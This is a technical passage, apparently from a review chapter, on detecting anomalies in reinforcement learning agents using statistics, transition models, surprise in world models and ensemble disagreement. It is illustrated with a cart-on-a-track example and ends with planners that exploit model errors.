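For example, suppose the cart's sensor has random noise with standard deviation σ, independent from one reading to the next. The difference between two successive readings then has noise variance 2σ². Now suppose a fault gives the noise in successive readings a correlation of φ without making the noise any larger. The variance of the difference becomes 2σ²(1 − φ), so with φ = 0.95 the standard deviation falls from 1.41σ to 0.32σ. The fault has made the readings easier to predict, so a detector that looks for large prediction errors gives a lower score. If the noise in each reading is instead correlated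 with the noise two steps earlier and independent of the noise one step earlier, the variance of the difference stays at 2σ² and the one-step prediction error doesn't change.

Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten readings of each sensor and computes statistics from them, 794 per sensor according to Aljaafari and colleagues. The statistics include the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between readings one or more steps apart, which would expose both of the faults just described. An isolation forest then scores the statistics for each sensor, and DEXTER averages the scores.

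An isolation forest consists of many random trees. Each tree picks a statistic at random, splits the training windows at a random value of it, and repeats this within each part to separate the windows from one another. A new window that reaches the end of a tree after few splits is unusual, so short paths give high scores. All the splits lie within the range of the training data, so a value far outside the range gets the same score as one just outside it.

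DEEDEE, the 2025 successor to DEXTER, keeps the isolation forests but replaces the 794 statistics with two, at about one six-hundredth of the computing cost. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how closely the last reading resembles the earlier ones:

k = s · exp(−d / σ²),

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the last reading and each earlier one in the window, and s and σ are constants. Take a window of three readings, with s = 1 and σ² = 5. An ordinary run gives readings such as 3, 4 and 5 m, so d = 1² + 2² = 5 and k = 0.37. On the slippery floor the readings might be 3.8, 4.4 and 5.0 m, so d = 0.6² + 1.2² = 1.8 and k = 0.70. Fault B therefore changes the second statistic, with no world model involved. But these detectors don't receive the commands. If the cart had sometimes driven slowly on purpose during training, windows like the second one would be normal,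 and the detector could not tell a slow command from a slippery floor.

### Running sums

A weak but lasting fault may never produce one striking score. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become significant:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k).

Here e_t is any score, ν is its normal average, and k is a small slack that pulls the sum back to zero when nothing is wrong.

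Suppose the floor is only slightly slippery, so that each command moves the cart 0.95 m. Let e_t be the shortfall in standard deviations, which normally averages 0 and now averages 1. A detector that requires a shortfall of 3 on a single step has a 2.3% chance of an alarm at each step, so it needs 44 steps on average. With k = 0.5, the running sum grows by about 0.5 per step and passes a threshold of 5 after about ten steps. Both rules give fewer than one false alarm in 700 normal steps if the errors are Gaussian. The best slack k is half the expected shift, because each step's log-likelihood ratio for a shift of size δ over no shift is δ(e_t − δ/2).

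CUSUM is less suited to brief anomalies. A single shortfall of 3.2 would set off the one-step alarm but raise the sum by only 2.7, about half the sum's alarm threshold. A sum for shortfalls also does not detect movements that are too long, so detectors usually run a second sum for those.

Nasvytis and colleagues add CUSUM to DEXTER to make DEXTER+C. They estimate the average score from half of a set of held-out normal runs. On the other half, they compute the running sum, record its peak in each run, and set the threshold so that 1% of these peaks exceed it. As printed, however, the procedure lets the sum fall below zero during calibration, while in use the sum resets to zero instead. The sum can therefore climb higher in use on the same data, and the false-alarm rate may exceed 1%.

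### Errors in predicted transitions

Detectors that score transitions compare what happened with a prediction. An agent that has a world model can use it to make the prediction, and *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models* (2023) uses the mismatch between the model's imagined states and the observed states as a novelty score.

An early detector with its own model, on which later ones build, is the recurrent implicit quantile network, or RIQN, which Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, designed to forecast several steps ahead. It works as follows:

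1. A network with memory processes the observations up to Δ steps ago.
2. For each sensor, it takes a random fraction u between 0 and 1 and outputs the value below which the next reading should fall with probability u. Different values of u give different random forecasts.
3. The network feeds the forecast back in as if it were a real reading and forecasts the following step, until it reaches the present.
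4. Five networks make eight such forecasts each, and the anomaly score is the average distance between the 40 forecasts ô and the actual observation o: A = (1/40) · Σ |o − ô|.

A longer horizon makes a small, steady change easier to detect. On the slippery floor, the cart falls 0.4 m behind a one-step forecast, or 8 standard deviations. After four commands it is 1.6 m behind, but the normal spread has only doubled, to 0.05 × √4 = 0.10 m, so the deviation is 16 standard deviations. In general, the number of standard deviations grows with the square root of the horizon. In practice, the network's errors also build up when it takes its own forecasts as input. To limit this, Danesh and Fern train it partly on such forecasts.

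They also warn that forecasting Δ steps ahead delays detection by at least Δ steps, which is too pessimistic for a sudden sensor fault. The detector makes a new forecast at every step, so when the fault begins, it already has a forecast for that moment. A slippery floor, however, does take Δ commands to produce its full deviation.

RIQN receives no commands, only readings. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, PEDM, by Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, takes in both and predicts one step ahead. Each of its M networks outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state, given the present state and action. PEDM draws K samples from each network and keeps only the smallest error:

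z = min over m and k of ‖s′ − ŝ^(m,k)‖².

The minimum prevents false alarms where normal outcomes vary a lot. If the cart's wheels sometimes stick in normal operation, an advance moves it either 1 m or not at all. The average prediction falls between these outcomes and matches neither, but many scattered samples probably include one close to each.

The minimum also makes PEDM less sensitive to real anomalies. Suppose it draws 100 samples for an advance from 4 m. On a normal floor, the nearest sample is typically about a millimetre from the new reading. On the slippery floor, the reading is 4.6 m and the lowest sample will be near 4.87 m, so the smallest error is about 0.27 m instead of 0.4 m, which is still a clear signal. But if the networks predict a wide spread, because the region is noisy or they had little data there, a sample may land near an anomalous outcome by chance.

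### What a conformal threshold guarantees

A conformal threshold uses the ranks of scores from normal operation to limit false alarms, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. With n calibration scores and a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For the surgical robot's 19 runs and α = 5%, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score. The limit holds if the new score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, meaning every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely.

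Prashant and colleagues combine this idea with a conditional autoencoder, which rebuilds the next state from a compressed code and the previous state. Because the policy is frozen, the previous state also largely determines the action. They train N of these autoencoders (five in their experiments) and run the agent for M more steps in its training environment, which gives M × N rebuilding errors. They sort these errors and, for a chosen δ between 0 and 1, set the threshold to the error at position δ × M × N. The detector raises an alarm only if all N errors for a new transition are at or above the threshold.

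They state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, meaning that the detector catches at least that share of anomalies. The calibration can't support such a claim. It uses normal transitions only, so it contains no information about how anomalies will score. What it does control is the score of normal transitions. A normal error reaches the threshold with a probability of about 1 − δ, so 1 − δ is roughly an upper limit on the *false*-alarm rate per step. (The limit is approximate because neighbouring steps in a run resemble each other.)

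With δ = 0.05, a single autoencoder would raise an alarm on about 95% of normal steps. It would also catch at least about 95% of anomalies, provided it reconstructs them no better than normal transitions, but an alarm that went off at random 95% of the time would catch about 95% too. Prashant and colleagues accept that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, and they use several autoencoders to reduce them. Requiring all the autoencoders to agree also lowers the detection rate, so even the conditional guarantee no longer holds. With δ = 0.95, the same procedure becomes an ordinary conformal detector, which limits false alarms to about 5% of steps without guaranteeing any detection rate.

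Using an autoencoder here still makes sense because it tends to reconstruct rare states badly. Its error can therefore rise in places the agent seldom visited in training, even when the dynamics there are normal.

### Calibrated and smoothed likelihood

The most recent transition detector, ACTI-Forward, came from a negative result. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared a model that predicts the next state from the present one with a model that predicts backwards. They hoped this comparison (ACTI) would cancel out difficulties common to both directions. To check this, they tested the forward model alone, with everything else the same. It separated normal from anomalous steps about as well as ACTI did and raised its first alarm about two steps sooner, so they recommend using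 the forward model alone.

ACTI-Forward computes its score in four steps:

1. A small network f predicts the change in state from the present state and the command. The residual is e = (s′ − s) − f(s, a).
2. The detector treats normal residuals as Gaussian with covariance Σ and computes how unlikely the new one is, as a negative log-likelihood: i = ½ eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e, plus a constant.
3. It compares this with the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at the same time step of 20 normal runs: z_t = |i − μ(t)| / σ(t).
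4. It averages z over the last 20 steps.

For the cart, i is half the square of the transition score. On normal steps it averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Fault B gives i = 32 and z = 31.5/0.71, or about 45, at every command. Fault C gives i = 800 and z of about 1,130 at its onset. On a long track, smoothing would prolong the signal, because that one value would keep the 20-step average near 57 for 20 steps. Fault A gives i = 0 and z = 0.71, which is an ordinary score.

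Comparing each time step with its own history helps because prediction errors normally rise at certain moments, such as when a lander touches the ground. It works best if runs keep to similar timing, since a run that starts late could be compared with the wrong moment. The absolute value in the third step makes unusually small errors count as well as large ones, which gives the detector at least a chance of detecting noise that has become correlated over time.

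Smoothing delays the first alarm by a few steps, since an average takes time to rise. In the ACTI experiments, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from further normal runs, so about 5% of normal steps would raise an alarm. An operator who wants few alarms per run would need a higher threshold. Speed is less of a problem, since even the two-model version took about 2 microseconds per transition, compared with about 220 for PEDM and about 18,000 for DEXTER.

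### Familiar transitions in unfamiliar territory

The score of zero for fault A assumes that the transition model has learned the rule "an advance adds 1 m" and applies it at 14 m, which a neural network may not do. Kang and colleagues found that outputs often drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs. If the cart's model predicts the next reading directly, this drift might give a prediction of 6 m where the true answer is 15 m, and the large error would set off an alarm. If the model predicts the *change* in the reading, as ACTI-Forward does, the constant would be close to 1 m, the correct change. This design would be more accurate but would miss the new track. This again extrapolates from results on images and text, but it suggests that a transition detector that responds to unfamiliar places may do so only because its model predicts poorly there.

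Haider and colleagues found the same pattern with a robot arm. When they placed the box near the edges of the table, the nearest-neighbour detector did better than PEDM, because the position was unusual but the arm and box still moved predictably. PEDM did slightly better when they made the box 20 times heavier, because the box looked the same but moved differently.

Detectors that score single readings miss a delayed sensor, because every late reading was normal a moment earlier. Detectors that score transitions catch the delay only when something changes. In the earlier example of readings that arrive one step late, the repeated reading of 3 m scores 20, but every later advance looks normal. The next sign of the delay comes after the command to stop, when the reading moves from 10 to 11 m. By then the cart has already passed the dock.

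One possible remedy is to combine the two kinds of score. Mittag and colleagues did this by adding an occupancy score, the Mahalanobis distance of each state and action from those in normal runs, to ACTI, but it brought no improvement. However, all four anomalies in their main comparison (sensor noise, sensor dropout, a shift in the readings and a stuck actuator) also disturb the transitions, so the test provides little evidence about cases like fault A.

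How the scores are combined matters too. Applying the Mahalanobis formula to a pair of successive readings, o and o′, adds the squares of the cart's two scores:

z = ((o − 5)/3)² + ((o′ − o − 1.00)/0.05)².

Fault A gives a total score of 9 + 0 = 9. If both parts are Gaussian, a false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 9.21 for the sum, so the detector just misses the new track. The position score alone would catch it, because its threshold would be only 6.63. The transition term adds nothing to the score under fault A, but its normal variation raises the threshold. Two separate alarms, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, avoid most of this loss. The position alarm then sounds at 2.81 standard deviations, which is below fault A's 3, and the transition alarm still catches fault B. If the first step goes unrecorded, fault C remains undetected, and the cart needs its rangefinder to catch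 it.

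## Surprise in learned world models

Researchers use "surprise" to mean how far an observation departs from a world model's prediction, but they measure it in several ways that can give very different results for the same event.

### Errors, likelihoods and beliefs

Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 definitions from neuroscience and machine learning. Most detectors use one of these:

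- Prediction error is the distance between the predicted observation ŷ and the actual one y, written |y − ŷ|, or its square.
- Negative log-likelihood, or Shannon surprise, is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gave to what then happened.
- Bayesian surprise is how far the observation moves a belief. It is a divergence between the belief before the observation and the belief after it.

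The usual divergence is that of Kullback and Leibler, or KL divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log(q(z) / p(z)), summed over the possible values of z.

It is zero when q and p are the same distribution and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

On the slippery floor, the cart's prediction error is 0.4 m. The model expected a spread of 0.05 m, so the negative log-likelihood is 32 plus a term that depends only on the spread. If the model had expected a spread of 0.4 m, the error would be the same but the 32 would be 0.5. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the two measures rank Gaussian observations in the same order when the spread is the same at every step and for every sensor.

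Bayesian surprise requires a belief that can change. Suppose the cart's model estimates the average advance from n earlier ones. One advance of 0.6 m moves this estimate by 0.4/(n + 1) m, and the Bayesian surprise is about 32/n nats. This is about 0.3 nats after 100 advances and 0.003 after 10,000, although the floor is equally slippery in both cases. In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) regard this declining sensitivity as a weakness. Their example is the J particle, which physicists found to live unusually long. A single observation of it would hardly have changed a well-supported belief about the lifespans of particles.

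Shannon surprise has a different weakness. It can be high even when there is nothing to learn from an observation, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with darts that land uniformly at random. On a board with 1,000 equally likely fields, every throw has a surprise of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

### Two estimates of the same state

The best-known family of agents with world models is Dreamer. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present its third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Its policy learns from sequences that the world model imagines. The model describes the present situation with a short code called the latent state, written z in this section. At each step it does the following:

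1. It updates a summary h of the past, using the previous summary, the previous latent state and the last action: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
2. It predicts the present latent state from this history alone, which gives a distribution p(z | h).
3. When the new image x arrives, it infers the latent state from the history and the image together, which gives p(z | h, x).

The agent's surprise is the divergence between the two distributions:

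KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)].

Training reduces this divergence. It also requires a decoder to rebuild the image from h and z, so the model can't make the code easy to predict by storing no information in it. DreamerV3 stops reducing the divergence once it falls below 1 nat, so ordinary steps can still produce some surprise.

This is a Bayesian surprise, but the belief is about the present state, not a fixed property such as the average advance. Each step brings a new state and a new belief, so the surprise doesn't fade just because the model has seen a lot of data.

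Suppose the cart has a camera and a model of this type, whose latent state is one of ten positions from 1 to 10 m. The cart is at 4 m and receives the command to advance. From the history, the model gives 5 m a probability of 0.90, and 4 m and 6 m a probability of 0.05 each. If the image then clearly shows the cart at 5 m, the divergence is −ln 0.90, or 0.11 nats. If the wheels spin and the cart stays at 4 m, which is a transition anomaly, the image shows 4 m and the divergence is −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats. The divergence is also 3.00 nats for an observation anomaly in which the cart reaches 5 m as usual but somebody has knocked the camera, so that the image shows the cart at 4 m.

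Engineers who use surprise therefore have to assume a cause. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) added noise to DreamerV3's sensors in two simulators, one for urban driving, and found that its surprise grew with the intensity of the noise. When readings looked abnormal, their agent switched to the combination of sensors with the lowest surprise. This worked well in their tests, in which only sensors failed and at least one always worked. After a change in the floor, the same rule could reject a working sensor for correctly reporting an unexpected result.

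For agents with a single camera, another score should distinguish the causes of surprise better. It measures the model's error in rebuilding the current image after its history is cleared. A corrupted image scores high, but an ordinary image that follows the wrong action should not, because the model no longer has the history that made the image unexpected.

Low surprise doesn't prove that conditions are normal either. The divergence compares two outputs of the same model, and on an unfamiliar track both could give the same wrong position.

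### An inequality in place of a threshold

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use Dreamer's surprise to detect anomalies without a hand-set threshold. A conformal threshold can be calibrated on normal runs alone, so their claim that choosing a threshold requires some advance knowledge of the anomalies is too strong. However, their method needs no calibration runs at all.

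The method compares the model's full inference, p(z | h, x), with what the model infers when part of its input is missing. An empty history, h₀, stands in for the missing past:

- D_history = KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] leaves out the image. This is the ordinary surprise.
- D_image = KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)] leaves out the history.
- D_neither = KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] leaves out both.

A step counts as normal if

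D_history ≤ D_neither − D_image.

The right-hand side measures how much closer the model gets to its full inference with the image alone than with no information. In familiar conditions, the image should help a lot, and the history should already predict most of what the image shows. The model recomputes both sides at every step, so the limit adapts to the situation.

For the cart, suppose that without any information the model gives each of the ten positions a probability of 0.1, and that a clear image alone gives the correct position a probability of 0.95. The values in nats are then:

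| Situation | D_history | D_neither | D_image | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal advance to 5 m | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.05 | 2.25 | normal |
| Wheels spin, cart stays at 4 m | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.05 | 2.25 | novel |
| Smudged image, cart at 5 m | 0.11 | 2.30 | 3.91 | −1.61 | novel |

When the wheels spin, the limit is positive but the surprise exceeds it. The smudge makes the image look like a cart at 9 m, so the image alone gives 5 m a probability of only 0.02, while the full inference follows the history and stays at 5 m. The estimate from the image alone is therefore worse than one made with no information, which makes the limit negative. The surprise is a divergence and can't be negative, so the method flags such a step however small the surprise is. A threshold on surprise alone would have missed this fault, because D_history is the same as in a normal advance.

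The mathematical support for the inequality is limited. Zollicoffer and colleagues derive it for a model that matches the true probabilities and has a surprise of zero, which is impossible if the environment is random. They also note that KL divergence is not a true distance, so a step can violate the inequality without any novelty. Their main support is empirical. Early in training the method flagged everything, but as the model learned, its average surprise in the normal environment fell below the limit and stayed there. Because the method has no threshold, an operator can't adjust it to get fewer false alarms or faster detection.

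### Changed images and changed mechanics

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the inequality with DreamerV2 in MiniGrid (small grid worlds), Atari games and DeepMind Control (simulated bodies with joints, which the agent saw as images). They trained an agent in each normal environment, changed the environment, and recorded 300 episodes without retraining the agent. For comparison, they used RIQN, the detector that forecasts several steps ahead, and tuned it for each environment.

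The inequality's false-alarm rate was at most 0.01 in every environment. RIQN's was between 0.17 and 0.43 in the Atari games, 0.52 in MiniGrid and 0.28 on average in DeepMind Control. If these rates are per time step, even 0.01 could mean a false alarm in most long runs.

The DeepMind Control results can be divided into changes to the image and changes to the mechanics. The table gives averages over the tasks and leaves out longer limbs and larger heads, which alter both the image and the mechanics. In these averages, a reported AUROC of "0.99 or above" counts as 0.99.

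| Change | AUROC, surprise | AUROC, RIQN | Delay, inequality | Delay, RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy image noise | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Light image noise | 0.76 | 0.91 | 19 steps | 3 steps |
| Friction, damping or pole mass | 0.77 | 0.62 | 45 steps | 31 steps |

Dreamer's surprise was better than RIQN at ranking changes in mechanics but worse at ranking light noise. The false alarms and delays test the inequality itself, but the AUROC here doesn't, because it measures only D_history.

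RIQN's short delays are weak evidence that it detects changes well, because a detector that raises alarms on most normal steps will also raise one soon after any change. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, its false-alarm rate was as high as 68%. When damping increased sharply in that task, RIQN raised its first alarm in less than two steps, but its AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

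How quickly surprise reveals an anomaly probably depends on how much the anomaly changes the next image. In the Atari game *Boxing*, the inequality reacted immediately when the two fighters swapped places or looked identical, but it took 53 steps when one of the agent's arms stopped working. Appearance alone doesn't explain this difference, because in MiniGrid the inequality also reacted immediately when the researchers reversed every movement command, which changes only the mechanics. A reversed movement gives the agent a different view at once, while a stiffer joint barely alters the next frame. For a four-legged robot with stiffer joints, surprise had an AUROC of 0.51 and an average delay of about 100 steps.

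As with the lunar lander, a high AUROC did not guarantee quick detection. When gravity in the game *Seaquest* gradually increased, the AUROC was 0.95, but the inequality took 46 steps to detect the change.

### Surprise when nothing has changed

High surprise can also come from a gap in training. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe an agent that learned to go from the left of a small grid world, through a door, to a goal on the right. It had no reason to look back, so its world model was trained on too few views of the door from the other side. They then disabled the goal and counted only contact with the disabled goal as novel. The inequality also flagged unfamiliar views around the door, and its accuracy was 0.49. When they trained the agent from both sides and repeated the same test in the same environment, accuracy rose to 0.91.

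Randomness causes surprise that no amount of training removes. This is a known problem in research on curiosity, where an agent receives extra reward for reaching situations that its model predicts badly. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the "noisy TV" problem. An agent that finds a television showing static keeps watching, because it can never predict the next frame and so keeps earning reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by adding a television to a maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly, though some eventually did. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent rewarded for raw prediction error failed completely when some cells of its environment were random.

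Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little similar training data, randomness, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find a good solution. Only the first indicates novelty. To avoid errors from randomness, they train a network to reproduce the output that a second network, whose weights are random but fixed, gives for each observation. That output depends only on the observation, so randomness in the transition can't cause an error. But if the observation itself includes the static, every frame is new, and *Curiosity-Critic* found that the method then fails in the same way.

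The problem is milder for an anomaly detector, which can learn how much surprise is normal. Suppose the cart's camera also sees a panel of 20 lamps, each on or off at random with equal probability. Every pattern has a surprise of 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, compared with 3.00 nats for the spinning wheels. A threshold of 10 nats would flag the lamps at every step. Subtracting the expected 13.9 nats prevents these false alarms, provided the model assigns the correct probabilities to the lamps.

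The inequality can make this correction by itself. The lamps add 13.9 nats to both D_history and D_neither, because the model predicts them equally badly with or without a history. D_image doesn't change, since the image shows the lamps. A normal advance still counts as normal, since 13.97 ≤ 16.11, and spinning wheels still count as novel, since 16.86 > 16.11. A trained network may not predict the lamps equally well with and without a history, in which case the correction would not be exact.

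A model that keeps learning has the opposite problem, because its surprise fades while the change is still there. Suppose the cart's model corrects its expected advance by 10% of the error after every step. On the slippery floor, the first error is 0.4 m, or 8 standard deviations. After ten corrections the error is 0.14 m, or 2.8 standard deviations, and an alarm set at 3 stops, even though a frozen policy still has not adapted to the floor. A world model with a memory can adapt within a single run even if its weights are fixed. Ermolov and Sebe (2020), in *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, use this effect deliberately, so that a room the agent has already visited in an episode gives a smaller prediction error than an unseen one.

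### Separating ignorance from randomness

An ensemble of models can estimate not only epistemic uncertainty but also the aleatoric kind, which comes from randomness. Suppose each of M models predicts the next reading as a Gaussian with mean μ_m and variance σ_m². The variance of their combined prediction is

(1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The average of the variances estimates randomness, and the spread of the means, usually called disagreement, estimates ignorance.

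If the cart's wheels stick half the time and every model has been trained on many examples of this, all of them predict an average advance of 0.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Their disagreement is zero, even though the cart moves either 0 or 1 m and the predicted average is always wrong by half a metre. On a surface absent from the training data, the models might predict 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 m, and this disagreement would indicate that they lack the data to predict reliably. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses disagreement as a reward for exploration, so that an agent seeks out what its model could still learn. Once the models have trained on the new data, their predictions converge and the reward disappears. Disagreement is also more practical than surprise because it can be computed before the agent acts.

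But disagreement can reveal ignorance only if the unfamiliar condition affects inputs that the models receive and use. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this with a simulated pusher that moves a T-shaped block. They trained three copies of a world model to predict features of the next image from the last three frames, the pusher's position and speed, and its actions. They changed the environment partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the change.

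On a slippery floor, the models' error in predicting the block's position rose to 2.79 times its normal value and surprise rose to 2.08 times, but disagreement between the models fell to 0.77 times. A detector based on disagreement flagged 2% of these runs, fewer than the 5% it would flag by mistake in normal conditions. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

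A slippery floor can't be seen in a single image, but it shows in how the block moves across three frames, so the models could in principle have used that information. Khan and Šiljak altered the inputs and found that the models used the block's position in past frames but ignored how it had responded to the pusher, so all three models made the same mistake. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help and that the models need a different architecture. Their evidence comes from one task and from ensemble members with far less training than the original model, though they found that the original also ignored the block's response to the pusher.

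Whether something counts as randomness or ignorance therefore depends on the model as well as the world. Suppose the cart trains on floors that differ in grip. A model that receives only the current reading and command would treat the length of each advance as random, and more data of the same kind would not help. A model that also receives the previous reading and command could infer the grip from the last advance and predict the next one.

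## World models used for planning and for monitoring robots

Many agents use their world model to decide what to do. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A planner can run candidate action sequences through the model and carry out the one with the best predicted outcome. Or a policy can train on runs imagined by the model, as Dreamer's does. Such a policy may never use the model after training, but it can keep any biases it learned from the model.

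Whether a world model is used for planning or for monitoring, an error in it can change the agent's behaviour. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot approaches an obstacle that its camera can't see. If the model's internal state no longer includes the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and the robot may detect the obstacle too late to stop.

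### Plans that exploit model errors

Suppose a side track also leads from the cart's starting point to the dock. The main track takes ten commands and the side track six. The counter subtracts 1 for each command and adds 20 at the dock. The side track has a locked gate at 3 m, but the training runs covered only the main track and the first 2 m of the side track. The cart's model has learned that an advance moves the cart forward 1 m, and it applies this rule everywhere.

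| Route | Predicted value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Side track | 20 − 6 = 14 | 0 − 6 = −6 |

The planner chooses the side track only because of the error. On the fourth command the model predicts a reading of 4 m, but the cart stays at 3 m, which gives a transition score of 20. This is not strictly a transition anomaly, because the gate was always there and planning led the agent to a place where the model was wrong. But a detector that compares outcomes with predictions would give the same score if the wheels had stuck.

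Ordinary tests of the model would not reveal the problem. If 99% of the recorded runs used the main track, the model's average error on them would be close to zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a policy searches for the actions with the highest predicted return, so it tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic. In supervised learning, prediction errors are often not exploited in this way. Pessimistic errors persist because the planner never collects the data that would correct them. If the model wrongly predicted a gate on an open track, for example, the planner would avoid that track.

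This happens even when the errors are unbiased. Suppose ten routes all have a true value of 10, and the model's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 11.5, and with 100 routes it will average about 12.5. A more thorough search therefore raises the estimated value of the chosen route, while its true value remains 10.

This is called model exploitation. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, express it as a bound:

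actual return ≥ predicted return − C.

For the side track, C must be at least 14 − (−6) = 20. In the bound they use, C grows with the largest mismatch between the model and the environment in the region where the agent uses the model. It also grows quickly with the length of the plan, because an error at one step affects every later step. If the mismatch is the same at every step and later rewards count fully, C is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + n for a plan of n steps. The sum is 55 for ten steps and 15 for five.

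Short plans are therefore one remedy. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions MBPO, a method that limits the length of imagined runs for this reason. But a planner that looks only five commands ahead doesn't predict any reward at the cart's dock on either track. The alternative is to keep long plans and restrict them to places where the model is accurate.

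### Subtracting uncertainty from reward

The agent can't measure the model's error before it acts, so it needs a substitute, usually the disagreement between several models. A planner can then subtract a multiple of this uncertainty u from the predicted reward r̂ at every step:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

MOPO, a method from 2020, lowers the predicted reward where its models are uncertain. MOReL, from the same year, instead ends an imagined run with a penalty once the run leaves the region where its models are reliable. Both were designed for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and so can't test an optimistic prediction by acting on it.

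Suppose the uncertainty is 0.05 per command on the parts of the track that training covered and 0.975 per command on the last 4 m of the side track. The total is 0.5 for the main track and 4 for the side track. With λ = 1, the values are 9.5 for the main track and 10 for the side track, so the planner still chooses the side track. With λ = 2, they are 9 and 6, and it chooses the main track. The planner's choice changes at λ = 4/3.5, or about 1.14.

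The right λ depends on how large the model's errors are, which the designer doesn't know. A high λ can also make the planner reject a good route. If the gate were open, the planner with λ = 2 would give up a route that was really worth 14. If all the models had learned the same simple rule and made the same predictions about the side track, its total uncertainty would be only 0.3, less than the main track's 0.5, and the planner would choose the side track whatever the value of λ.

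### How well uncertainty tracks real error

The most favourable evidence comes from models whose inputs are a robot's own joint angles and speeds. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe Infoprop, a method that ends an imagined run when the uncertainty of a single step, or the total over the run, is too high. With this method, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a hand-built model. Frauenknecht and colleagues review mostly their own methods and assume a model with enough capacity to represent the real dynamics.

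Some of the same researchers found that the approach works less well with models that learn from images. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained agents with Dreamer's type of world model on four simulated bodies, with five training runs each. They had the model predict 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, carried out the same actions in the simulator, and compared the body positions. The error grew in both cases, but disagreement among five extra predictors stayed low for the familiar starts. Disagreement was high at first for the unfamiliar starts, because the researchers had selected them that way, but it soon fell to the same level.

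Berger and colleagues attribute this to imagined runs drifting back to states that were common in training. The model might imagine the cart on the side track and, a step later, at a familiar point on the main track. From there, every prediction is easy and all the predictors agree, but the run no longer describes what the cart would do. The familiar states also tended to have high reward, because a trained agent spends most of its time in high-reward states. The imagined runs consistently overestimated reward, an error that planners exploit. The paper reports the drift as an observation and doesn't give a formal account of it.

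Other models fail differently. In Khan and Šiljak's block-pushing task, disagreement kept growing over 50 imagined steps, so there was no sign of the drift, but disagreement became less informative about which predictions were wrong. Part of the apparent success of such measures also comes simply from error and disagreement both growing with the length of an imagined run. As a result, when Khan and Šiljak pooled all the steps, a step counter ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

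In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested three families of models on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The table gives rank correlations between disagreement and error, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The studies measured error in different ways, so only large differences between correlations are meaningful.

| Model | Condition | Rank correlation |
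|---|---|---|
| Khan and Šiljak's block-pushing model | one step ahead | 0.56 |
| the same | 15 imagined steps ahead | 0.22 |
| PreJEPA, Cheetah | actions near those of the trained policy | 0.68 |
| the same | random actions | 0.03 |
| TD-MPC2, Cheetah | familiar and unfamiliar starts and actions | 0.78 |
| LeWorldModel, Cheetah | familiar and unfamiliar starts and actions | 0.42 |

Disagreement is thus most reliable for short predictions near the training data. Adding a term for distance from the training data is a natural correction. Vakalis found that this slightly improved the ranking for the PreJEPA models, on which the combined score was developed, but slightly worsened it for the other two families.

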